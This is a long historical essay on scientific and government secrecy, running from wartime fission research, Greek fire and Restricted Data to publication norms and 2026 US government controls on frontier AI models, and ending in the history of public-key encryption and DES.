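In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number, and Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested German graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany chose heavy water from Norway, and *Piles of piles* (2020) describes how Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. Weart thinks publishing the American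 number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

After the war, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg blamed Bothe for a careless experiment. But *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) simulated the experiment with modern data and found that Bothe had done it fairly well. Bothe measured his graphite's neutron absorption at 9.2 millibarns. After subtracting what he thought the impurities absorbed, he got 7.5 for carbon itself, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that a chain reaction would be impossible above 7.8.

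Park and colleagues put Bothe's graphite at 7.7 and pure carbon at only about 3.2. Part of his error came from using the same wrong value as Fermi for how carbon scatters neutrons. Most of the rest came from traces of boron, a very strong neutron absorber that Bothe's method could not detect. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who worked on the Allied bomb, also defended Bothe. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes him as saying that the measurements were correct but the graphite was impure.

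Fermi's unpublished number was 3.0. Heisenberg had predicted the same value from theory in 1939, so an American paper confirming it would have given the Germans a good reason to doubt Bothe's result and look for an impurity. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the impurity, boron, within a few months of Bothe's experiment, without American help. In February 1942 a German army review acknowledged the boron and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

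In January 1940, German industry lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite, and the steelworks needed all the coke they could get. The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite. They succeeded after finding unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and getting the government to give graphite production the highest wartime priority. Even Fermi's number was partly luck, because his method underestimated absorption. When his colleagues repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

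So the Germans learned about the boron on their own, but they lacked graphite that was pure enough. One objection is that an American paper in 1940 might have led them to look for purer graphite earlier, when the army was more patient. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount in 1940, but Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of a heat treatment that removes other impurities and leaves the boron.

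Secrecy also kept the information from allies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed their lead. Secrecy had a similar effect inside Germany, where the army passed reports only to people it thought needed them. Bothe apparently never learned directly what Hanle had found.

Historians also disagree about whether a better reactor programme would have given Hitler a bomb. Grace studied the effects of Szilard's efforts in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Two other explanations for Germany's failure to build a bomb are also unrelated to what American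 journals printed. Peierls thought the Germans overestimated the size of a weapon because they never carefully calculated how much material it needed. The physicist Klaus Gottstein argues that Germany stopped because a bomb would have cost too much and come too late to win the war.

Wellerstein thinks the campaign mattered most for the institutions it left behind. The failed pact of 1939 got physicists thinking about weapons and about reviewing papers for security, and the government later absorbed their review system into the bomb project's secrecy.

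### What others made of the silence

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals for responses to his work. He had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that nobody had cited the discovery or was publishing on fission at all. Flerov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research and build one too.

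Ball thinks the silence was bound to arouse suspicion, because fission had been one of the hottest subjects in physics. But Soviet leaders had better evidence than missing papers. Högselius and Klüppelberg explain in *Bomb geographies* that from the summer of 1941 Soviet intelligence was reporting large British and American efforts to build a fission weapon. According to Scientific Russia's biographical note *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed his suspicion. He could infer from the gap in the journals that something was happening, but spies could supply details. The gap may have drawn attention to the secret, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason for the Soviet programme.

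German physicists read the same journals and missed the clue. In British captivity in 1945, Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, remarked that he had seen no British or American work on it since January 1940, but there is no sign that this had alarmed him earlier. In early 1945 German intelligence asked an agent in the United States, who was under the FBI's control, where the Americans were making heavy water. The Americans were already running huge graphite reactors. Wellerstein finds that the German scientists were sure they were ahead and never checked. Flerov, by contrast, noticed the silence because he was looking for responses to his own work.

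General Groves, who ran the American project, seems to have understood that a complete absence of atomic research would look suspicious. When the Americans caught German agents in 1944, his security staff wanted to send a message in the agents' name saying that nobody in the United States was working on atomic energy. Groves instead invented a small programme at a few universities and named scientists who had nothing to do with the bomb. His biographer, Stan Norris, tells the story in a comment under Wellerstein's post. Wellerstein replied that an alert German reader would have asked where Fermi was.

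When scientists stop publishing on a subject, outsiders may also infer a secret that doesn't exist. In May 1943 Hitler discussed poison gas with Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben. Hitler believed that only Germany had the nerve agent tabun. Ambros wrongly told him that the Allies probably knew of it too. Germany never used it. The International Churchill Society (2022) suggests that Ambros may have noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on related chemicals. The censors were protecting DDT, an insecticide the Germans already knew about.

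If that is what happened, a pointless act of censorship may have helped prevent a massacre. But Ambros gave different reasons in his own account, which HistoryNet quotes. He said that information about tabun had come out as early as 1902 and that nerve agents appeared in patents, and he did not mention missing papers. He was speaking at his trial after the war, when he had every reason to present himself as the man who restrained Hitler. His account is therefore not very reliable either, but it is better evidence than a guess about which journals he read.

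### What made agreement possible

By the summer of 1940 the American physicists had several advantages that their successors might lack. They were few and mostly knew one another, so Breit could build a system by writing letters. They also feared the same enemy. In 1939 Fermi and Joliot had thought a bomb too remote to justify secrecy, and Szilard's arguments changed neither man's mind. The German victories of 1940 did far more to persuade people.

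Nearly every important American physics paper also went through one editor, John Tate of *Physical Review*. Breit didn't have to identify everyone who might work on uranium, because they would eventually send their papers to a journal. A physicist who agreed to wait could still prove when he had submitted his work. Szilard's telegram had offered the French the same protection, but they did not trust the others to wait, and a dated but unpublished manuscript would not have helped them raise money.

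### Attempts at publication norms in AI

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. It worried that work meant to make AI safer might also help others build more powerful AI sooner. It also expected its researchers to think more freely if they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish. Like Szilard with his reactor paper, MIRI could act without anyone else's agreement.

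This policy had no obvious benefit. In 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that the main research programme covered by the policy had largely failed. Outsiders could not judge whether the hidden ideas had been dangerous, promising or neither, and the companies building the most capable models had never agreed to follow MIRI's example.

A wider debate began in February 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat from such models. The team argued that malicious people could build their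 own anyway and that defenders needed something to study, so it published its code and shared the largest version with researchers who asked. Several months later it made everything public.

Over the next two years, groups proposed rules for the whole field. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) came out of workshops held with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits. The institute suggested expert panels to assess risky papers, stricter requirements for riskier research, and a record of papers that reviewers had rejected as too dangerous. It also suggested that researchers write down the likely effects of a project before starting it. In 2021 the Partnership on AI issued its own recommendations.

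In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. The Montreal institute worried that these statements would become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived work. The next year the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

An author writing an impact statement is supposed to think about harm but can still publish. NeurIPS also could not have withheld dangerous research as *Physical Review* did, because AI researchers usually post their papers online before a conference reviews them. If a reviewer rejected a paper as too dangerous, anyone could still download it.

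### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Shevlane and Dafoe propose a way to decide whether publishing research will increase or reduce deliberate misuse. How much attackers gain from publication depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Attackers gain little if they are skilled enough to find the knowledge themselves or too unskilled to apply it. Those who gain most can follow the method but could not have invented it. Releasing code or a finished model instead of a paper extends the benefit to less skilled people.

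Publication helps defenders if it tells them something they did not know, if it leads more people to work on a remedy, and if an effective remedy exists that people can adopt at a reasonable cost. A new kind of computer virus might meet all three conditions, but a better design for enriching uranium meets none, since it doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear weapon. Ball similarly distinguishes plutonium from the genome of a dangerous microbe, which can help researchers develop vaccines and tests.

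Publishing a software flaw is usually the better choice once the maker has had time to respond. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to millions of machines automatically, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Misuse of AI often exploits people's habits instead. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by telephone. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but it could mean monitoring private calls and flagging innocent ones. The Grover team also found that when it filtered out the fake articles its detector could catch, the ones that remained were harder to detect.

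Mechanical locks are an intermediate case. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Publishing this was normal in his field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete fix was to replace locks by hand, building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude tentatively that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper could harm security on balance and still be worth publishing.

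Researchers often say that holding back a result is pointless because someone else will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe make the controversial suggestion that researchers set this argument aside and ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow. That is a good answer to Joliot, who feared that others would publish first when the only other group in the race was offering to wait. It is less convincing for a researcher whose competitors have refused to cooperate, because she may lose the credit without keeping the result secret.

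The software comparison has also weakened since 2020, because flaws have become much easier to find but still take people time to fix, as the backlog in Anthropic's ledger shows. If a fix arrives late or never, publishing the flaw helps attackers more than defenders, even in software, where the case for openness was strongest.

### What the laboratories publish now

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave the model's test results but not its size, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was holding some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Large American companies now commonly publish long accounts of how they tested a new model for dangerous abilities, along with a good deal of safety research. They say much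 less about how they made the model capable, whereas DeepSeek was far more open about R1.

For Szilard's colleagues, silence meant giving up credit and perhaps a career. AI companies make their money from their models, and keeping their methods secret usually protects that income, so they don't need a pact to hide what rivals would copy. They would need one to withhold a dangerous result that they gain more by announcing than by hiding, but they have only some of the advantages the physicists had. Few companies can build a frontier model, and a hash can prove the date of a discovery as well as an editor's records could. But the companies compete, no single journal controls what they make public, and they don't all fear the same thing.

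Missing papers are also a weaker clue than they were in 1942, because companies now routinely hide their training methods. People who change employers or gossip are better sources, as the rumours before Anthropic's November 2026 paper showed.

The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI made the following month is closer to what Szilard wanted, because two rivals agreed to withhold the details of related discoveries. But the statement also tells everyone that there is something to look for, which Flerov had to infer from the absence of published papers. The agreement does not bind other companies or foreign governments, any of which could still publish, as Joliot did.

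## Secrets kept by governments

Szilard and Breit had to persuade physicists by letter, and physicists could legally ignore them. A government can pay for a secret weapon, choose who works on it and imprison anyone who talks. Before the nuclear age, two governments each kept a weapon secret for about a century or longer, but officials hardly used the weapons for fear of losing the secrets.

### Greek fire

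From the late seventh century, some Byzantine warships carried equipment that sprayed enemy ships with a burning liquid now called Greek fire. It stuck to whatever it touched, and water did not put it out. By tradition, an engineer named Kallinikos brought the weapon from Syria to Constantinople, the Byzantine capital, around 678, when an Arab fleet had been besieging the city for years. The Byzantines used it to drive off that fleet and a larger one in 717–718. In *The Technological Fix*, the historian Alex Roland (1995) considers Greek fire the first truly secret military technology.

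The Byzantine emperors divided the knowledge of Greek fire. Different people made the liquid, built the ships, made the spraying equipment, and operated it in battle. Roland writes that, apart from the emperor, perhaps only a single family understood all of it, and that they always stayed in Constantinople. A captured sailor could therefore tell the enemy only about his own job. Gizmodo's *Technologies that we've lost* recounts that in 814 the Bulgars captured 36 of the spraying tubes and a supply of the liquid. They apparently couldn't work out how to use them, because they lacked the operators' tacit knowledge.

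As far as historians know, no enemy ever learned the secret, but keeping it badly weakened the Byzantine fleets outside the capital. Emperors reserved Greek fire for the fleet that defended Constantinople. Roland explains that they denied it to the navy that guarded the trade routes, in case the Arabs captured it, and to the provincial fleets, in case a powerful family used it in a rebellion. Those fleets lost repeatedly without it. They failed to recapture Carthage in 698 and could not prevent the Arab conquests of Crete and Sicily, which began in the 820s. In 829 raiders from Crete destroyed an entire Byzantine fleet near the island of Thasos.

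So few people knew the whole method for making Greek fire that the Byzantines eventually lost it. Crusaders found no trace of the weapon when they captured Constantinople in 1204. Roland believes the secret had died out long before, perhaps as early as the tenth century, though he infers this from a lack of evidence. The weapon's reputation apparently went on discouraging Arab attacks even after nobody in the city could make it.

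### Lord Dundonald's war plans

In March 1812 Thomas Cochrane, a British naval captain who later became Earl of Dundonald, gave the prince regent plans for two weapons, one to bombard a French fleet at anchor and one to drive soldiers out of coastal forts with choking smoke. The prince passed the plans to a panel that included two admirals and the Duke of York. According to HistoryNet, the panel saw merit in the plans but feared that an enemy would learn of the weapons and use them against Britain. It rejected the plans, and Cochrane promised never to make the details public.

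Dundonald soon had good reasons to break his promise. After a stock-exchange scandal in 1814, he lost his freedom, his knighthood and his place in the navy. He then spent ten years commanding fleets for Chile, Peru, Brazil and Greece, where such a weapon might have been useful. Yet he seems to have told nobody. Hansard's *Case of the Earl of Dundonald* records a speaker in the House of Lords saying in 1846 that he had "strictly kept it to this hour".

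During the Crimean War, Dundonald offered to use his plans against the Russian forts at Kronstadt and Sevastopol. A committee of officers advised against it in August 1854. Dundonald then told the press that his devices, which he did not describe, could settle the conflict in little more than a week of fair weather. Some of his supporters suggested paying for the attack privately, although they did not know what it involved. In May 1855 a member of Parliament asked which experts had seen the plans. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, named three scientists, including Michael Faraday, but doubted there was any advantage in discussing the matter, according to Hansard. According to HistoryNet, the government was close to approving the attack when Sevastopol fell that September. The details appeared in print in 1908, when Palmerston's correspondence was published.

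The secret lasted 96 years, partly because Britain never used the weapons, so no crew had to learn how they worked and no enemy saw them in action. The secrecy probably changed little. Nobody knows whether the plans would have worked, and driving people out of a fort with smoke was an ancient idea. Germany began using poison gas on a large scale in 1915, seven years after the plans were published, but it relied on a modern chemical industry, about which Dundonald's papers contained no useful information.

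### Dividing the work on the atomic bomb

The American army took over the development of the atomic bomb in 1942. It vetted workers, censored their letters and tried to tell each of them only what the job required. At the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb, the colour of a badge showed what its wearer could know. *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein's review of Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, explains that clerks with blue badges could see names and schedules but no technical information. A technician with a red badge might know a great deal, but only about his own job.

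Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, thought such strict divisions would slow the work down, so he persuaded General Groves to let the leading scientists discuss problems across specialities at regular meetings. The divisions stayed in place elsewhere. Wellerstein guesses that before the bombing of Hiroshima perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew they were working on an atomic weapon.

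The secrecy also applied to politicians. In *Loose Talk*, another review of Wellerstein's book, Shapin (2021) notes that Groves could count only seven members of Congress who had officially been told. The project's leaders feared leaks, but they also feared that Congress might decide the bomb was a waste of money and stop paying for it. Even Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president in April 1945. At Potsdam that July, he told Stalin that the United States had a terrible new weapon. Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because a spy, Klaus Fuchs, had already told the Soviets about it.

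### The Smyth Report

The destruction of Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb was possible. Within days the government published the Smyth Report, its own history of the bomb project, which had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. The Soviets quickly translated it into Russian, and their scientists read it avidly. Even American physicists who had worked on the bomb learned from it what their colleagues had been doing.

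Groves had commissioned the report because he expected to have to account for the enormous sums he had spent. Officials decided that everything in it was already common knowledge among experts, would soon come out anyway, or was inessential to a country that wanted a bomb. It covered the basic physics, the organisation of the work and the main ways of producing the materials, but not how the plutonium bomb was set off. Bernstein thinks it mainly revealed how hard the materials were to make. The report also showed scientists the limits of what they could safely discuss.

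### Restricted Data

American officials had to decide whether to control the atomic bomb mainly by guarding information or by guarding materials. In September 1945 Truman told his secretary of state that there was no "precious secret" to steal. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, commissioned by the government in 1946, proposed international control of uranium and thorium and expected knowledge to become widespread once that control was in place. Wellerstein points out that facts and plans are easy to hide and pass on, whereas thousands of tons of ore and the factories that process it are not. But the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a system of control.

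In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons", as well as the production of fissionable material and its use for power. The category applied no matter who had produced the data, so if a physicist worked something out at home, without ever seeing a government document, the idea could be secret from the moment it occurred to him. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

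The law was awkward to enforce. If the Atomic Energy Commission censored an article, it confirmed that the article contained real secrets, and if it approved one, it seemed to confirm that the contents were correct. The commission therefore usually answered "no comment", but in 1950 it made an exception for a *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who was scrupulous about secrecy. The commission decided that Bethe gave something away just by writing on the subject, and it had several thousand copies of the magazine destroyed.

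Some of the secrets the government kept were not worth keeping. American work on controlled fusion, a possible source of electricity, stayed secret until 1958, when American, British and Soviet scientists presented their research at a conference in Geneva. Bernstein says the Russians turned out to have more to teach the Americans than the reverse.

### Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team. After Fuchs was arrested in London in 1950, David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was stunned that the spy had been "in the middle" of the work. Fuchs knew little about producing plutonium, but he gave the Soviets a great deal of information about the bomb's design. Dividing up the knowledge offered little protection against him because he was one of the scientists who needed a broad view of the project.

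The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, closely modelled on the American plutonium bomb, in August 1949. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had together saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Most historians estimate one to two years. Nobody can measure the saving exactly, because the Soviets had capable physicists of their own, who checked what the spies sent, and because they were short of uranium, which the spies could not supply.

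If those estimates are right, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet Union, a large country determined to build the bomb, by perhaps a year or two, until about 1950 or 1951. After Hiroshima, many American scientists had predicted that other countries might have the bomb in as little as five years, even without spies. Once the American monopoly ended in 1949, the official purpose of secrecy became helping the United States stay ahead.

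Secrecy might have done more to stop small countries and terrorists. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that the Atomic Energy Act may have helped, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else having one. But Bernstein and Wellerstein think the materials mattered more. Bernstein writes that the information has long been in circulation and that the uranium or plutonium is much harder to get. Wellerstein argues that whoever controls the enrichment plants can limit the spread of bombs even if secrecy fails, though he adds that nuclear control has always been a political problem too.

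### *The Progressive*, 1979

In 1979, a court considered whether a private citizen's ideas could be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they existed. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents. He had worked out the design from published material and interviews, because he wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons.

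The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred the magazine from publishing the article. He knew he was restricting freedom of the press, but he thought that wrongly allowing publication could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". While the magazine was appealing, an amateur researcher named Charles Hansen described similar ideas in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in September. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

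Warren's order delayed publication by about eight months. It also drew worldwide attention to a small magazine and showed readers that Morland was at least partly right. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether it can suppress an idea that someone has worked out independently. No public evidence shows that any country built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, and doing so would also have required an advanced nuclear industry.

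### What secrecy cost the government

In the years after the war, President Truman regarded the bomb as a last resort and generally avoided discussing it. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* reports that, as a result, only people in the Atomic Energy Commission knew how many bombs there were as the American stockpile grew. Truman and most of his senior officials had to decide when the country might go to war without knowing that number.

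The problem continued under President Eisenhower. The Strategic Air Command, the air force's bomber organisation, made its own plans, which assumed that it would use nearly all its weapons in a first strike, although Eisenhower opposed striking first. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the air force, found problems with the plans, but the command did not share its intelligence with them and could easily dismiss their criticism. Meanwhile, the arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons to about 18,000, far more than Eisenhower's strategy required. Secrecy contributed to this growth by excluding the people best placed to object, but the arsenal also grew because American bombers were vulnerable on their runways and planners expected many weapons to fail.

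Secrecy could also leave a president unaware of a project that the enemy knew about. For years, an American project called Venona decrypted Soviet intelligence messages. Officials thought it so sensitive that they did not tell President Truman, but Soviet spies had already told Moscow. Prosecutors could not use evidence from Venona at the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were accused of spying for the Soviets, because doing so would have exposed the project.

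The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought such failures were typical. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), he argued that people in a secret project who disagree about a technical question can't easily call in outside experts, so whoever has more power usually wins. They also avoid changing course if that would embarrass someone important. This may not matter much if the project only makes small improvements to a known design, but an ambitious project will probably go wrong several times before it succeeds, and its staff have to be able to admit when it does.

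The Manhattan Project, which was both very secret and very successful, looks like a counterexample. Kantrowitz answered that secrecy works well for a short time. The scientists brought habits of open criticism with them, and the war discouraged them from abusing secrecy for their own advancement. He expected such habits to decay if the secrecy continued. This claim is harder to accept, because some secret agencies and defence contractors have worked for decades without obviously getting worse. Secrecy may well do steady harm that a government can reasonably decide to accept. Oppenheimer's meetings are better evidence for Kantrowitz's basic point, because Groves accepted a greater risk of leaks to get a working bomb.

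### American controls on AI models in 2026

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework in which AI companies would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare.

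The government also used a compulsory measure, an export-control directive issued on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company said it could be sure of complying only by turning the models off for all its customers. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

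British customs officers failed for decades to stop the export of textile machines, but this order took effect almost immediately because Anthropic's customers had never had copies of the models. The government could not have withdrawn an open-weight model this way.

Later in the summer, the government's testing programme took shape largely in private. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, had a key role in the programme. The agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress were already criticising the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

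*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The administration had also asked companies to pause some research on breaking encryption. VandeHei did not name the models or say whether they included the two that Anthropic withdrew in June. He also did not name his sources, so outsiders can't judge how often or how firmly the government has intervened.

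VandeHei found it unclear why officials keep these decisions secret, and he thought the cooperation between government and industry was smart. One possible reason is that announcing a rejection would reveal to rivals that a model had some dangerous new ability, and roughly what it was. A vague announcement would avoid most of that risk, though. If the government blocks a model in secret, other companies can't tell whether officials treat their competitors the same way, and voters can't tell whether officials are preventing harm or doing favours. The Atomic Energy Act was very broad, but at least Congress debated it and anyone could read it. In Lawfare's view, the government now has a licensing system in practice, despite what the order said.

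### Should governments classify AI research?

A government that restricts only finished models leaves people free to publish the methods for training them. Mark and Scher therefore consider letting agencies classify AI research, even at private companies or universities, as they classify nuclear research. They argue that this could keep dangerous methods from criminals and rival countries. They also point out that governments usually regulate a technology after a disaster, which may be too late for AI more capable than people.

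Supporters of controls on AI often compare computer chips to uranium, because both are physical, expensive and hard to hide in large quantities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that relies heavily on monitoring chips. It would ban training that uses more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for training above 10^22. Inspectors would monitor every site with more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

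But restricting chips is less reliable than restricting uranium. Better design can reduce the uranium a bomb needs only so far, whereas researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of calculations, and nobody knows where this will stop. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They accept that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

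They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The estimate is from 2025 and concerns a halt to development, but classification faces the same problem. An American law that stopped Americans from publishing a training method could not stop DeepSeek from working it out independently, as the company largely did with the method behind o1. Classification would help most with an unusual discovery that few others were looking for.

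Classification would also disrupt AI companies. The Manhattan Project hired people for secret work from the start, but AI companies already employ many foreigners and would lose some of their best researchers under a security system that excluded them. Something similar happened to Anthropic in June, when the export directive cut off its own staff. Classification could also make AI less safe, because fewer outsiders could look for mistakes, as Trail of Bits did with Google's zero-knowledge proof.

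In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech would be a further obstacle. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They think academic research would have the strongest protection and commercial research might have less.

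The government would probably find it easier to restrict the release of a model's weights than to suppress a paper explaining how to train the model. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. The courts that heard his case sided with him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Its decision is not binding on other courts, but Mark and Scher infer from it that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms people write to train a model and probably does not protect the weights, because people do not use weights to explain ideas to one another.

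Even a valid law might be hard to enforce. Prosecutors often avoid trials over secret information because they might have to reveal more of it in court. Mark and Scher also think that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could classify private AI research, and that an agency's usual procedures might be too slow to keep up with the field.

The result of a lawsuit to block an AI paper would probably depend on what the paper described. Warren blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb because he could imagine a specific catastrophe. A judge might do the same for a paper on how to make a model design a particular weapon. The government would find it much harder to show that a more efficient training method posed an immediate threat, even though such a method might eventually matter more.

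## Hidden discoveries in cryptography

Governments were keeping mathematical discoveries about ciphers secret long before anyone proposed classifying AI research. British officials hid a new way of encrypting messages, and American officials hid a powerful way of attacking ciphers. Academics later discovered both independently, so we can say fairly precisely how long the secrecy lasted and what it achieved.

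### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, anyone who wanted to send a secret message had to share a key with the recipient beforehand, often by courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. The recipient makes two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. In the best-known version, RSA, the recipient multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. With the toy primes 5 and 11, the public key is 55 and the exponent 3. To send the number 8, the sender calculates 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 17. The recipient raises 17 to the power 7, the private exponent, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 8. Anyone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out the private exponent. Real keys use a product of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical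 way to split such a number into its primes on an ordinary computer.

James Ellis, an engineer at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, took up the problem in the late 1960s, when the armed forces were worried about the cost of delivering keys. He had read a wartime American report suggesting that the person receiving a telephone call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. This gave the recipient a part in the encryption, which ordinary ciphers did not. In January 1970 Ellis showed that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he had no practical way to do it.

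James Ellis's colleagues at GCHQ spent more than three years looking for a practical method of public-key encryption. Clifford Cocks, who joined in September 1973, heard about the problem and solved it at home one evening in about half an hour. The rules forbade him to write anything down there, so he had to remember the answer until morning. His scheme was a special case of RSA. Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks, tried to find a flaw in it. By 1974 he had instead found a way for two people to agree on a secret key by exchanging numbers in public.

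In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption and a key exchange like Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found RSA in April 1977. Nobody had told any of them that it could be done, so they started with less information than the researchers who matched Google's hidden circuits.

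GCHQ stayed silent for another twenty years. Diffie heard a rumour and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis told him almost nothing. The agency released the papers in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. They included a history Ellis had written ten years earlier, in which he explained that scientists want to publish first, whereas cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know least about it.

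GCHQ gained little from the secret. Computers in the early 1970s were too slow to make the method practical, and there is no public evidence that the agency used it much before the academics published. The released papers also lack the digital signature, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976 and browsers now use to help check that they have reached the right bank. GCHQ may have benefited a little from the public's ignorance, because part of its job was to read other people's messages, but few people outside governments and banks encrypted anything in 1973. MIT patented RSA, and the company its inventors founded sold for roughly $200 million in 1996. By then any student could look up the method, and GCHQ was hiding only the fact that it had discovered it first.

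### The attack that DES could resist

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards wanted a single cipher that government offices and businesses could both use. IBM designed one, the NSA helped evaluate it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. It scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, each of which passes the data through eight lookup tables called S-boxes. The government published the tables but did not fully explain how the designers had chosen the numbers in them.

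Diffie and Hellman suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes. They also objected to the 56-bit key, and estimated that a $20 million machine could try every possible key in about a day. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted a 48-bit key and had compromised with IBM.

In 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions in each pair differ. An ideal cipher would make every difference about equally likely, but in a real one a given change to an S-box's input tends to produce certain changes in its output, so some differences appear too often. The attacker can then check which guess about part of the key best explains the pattern.

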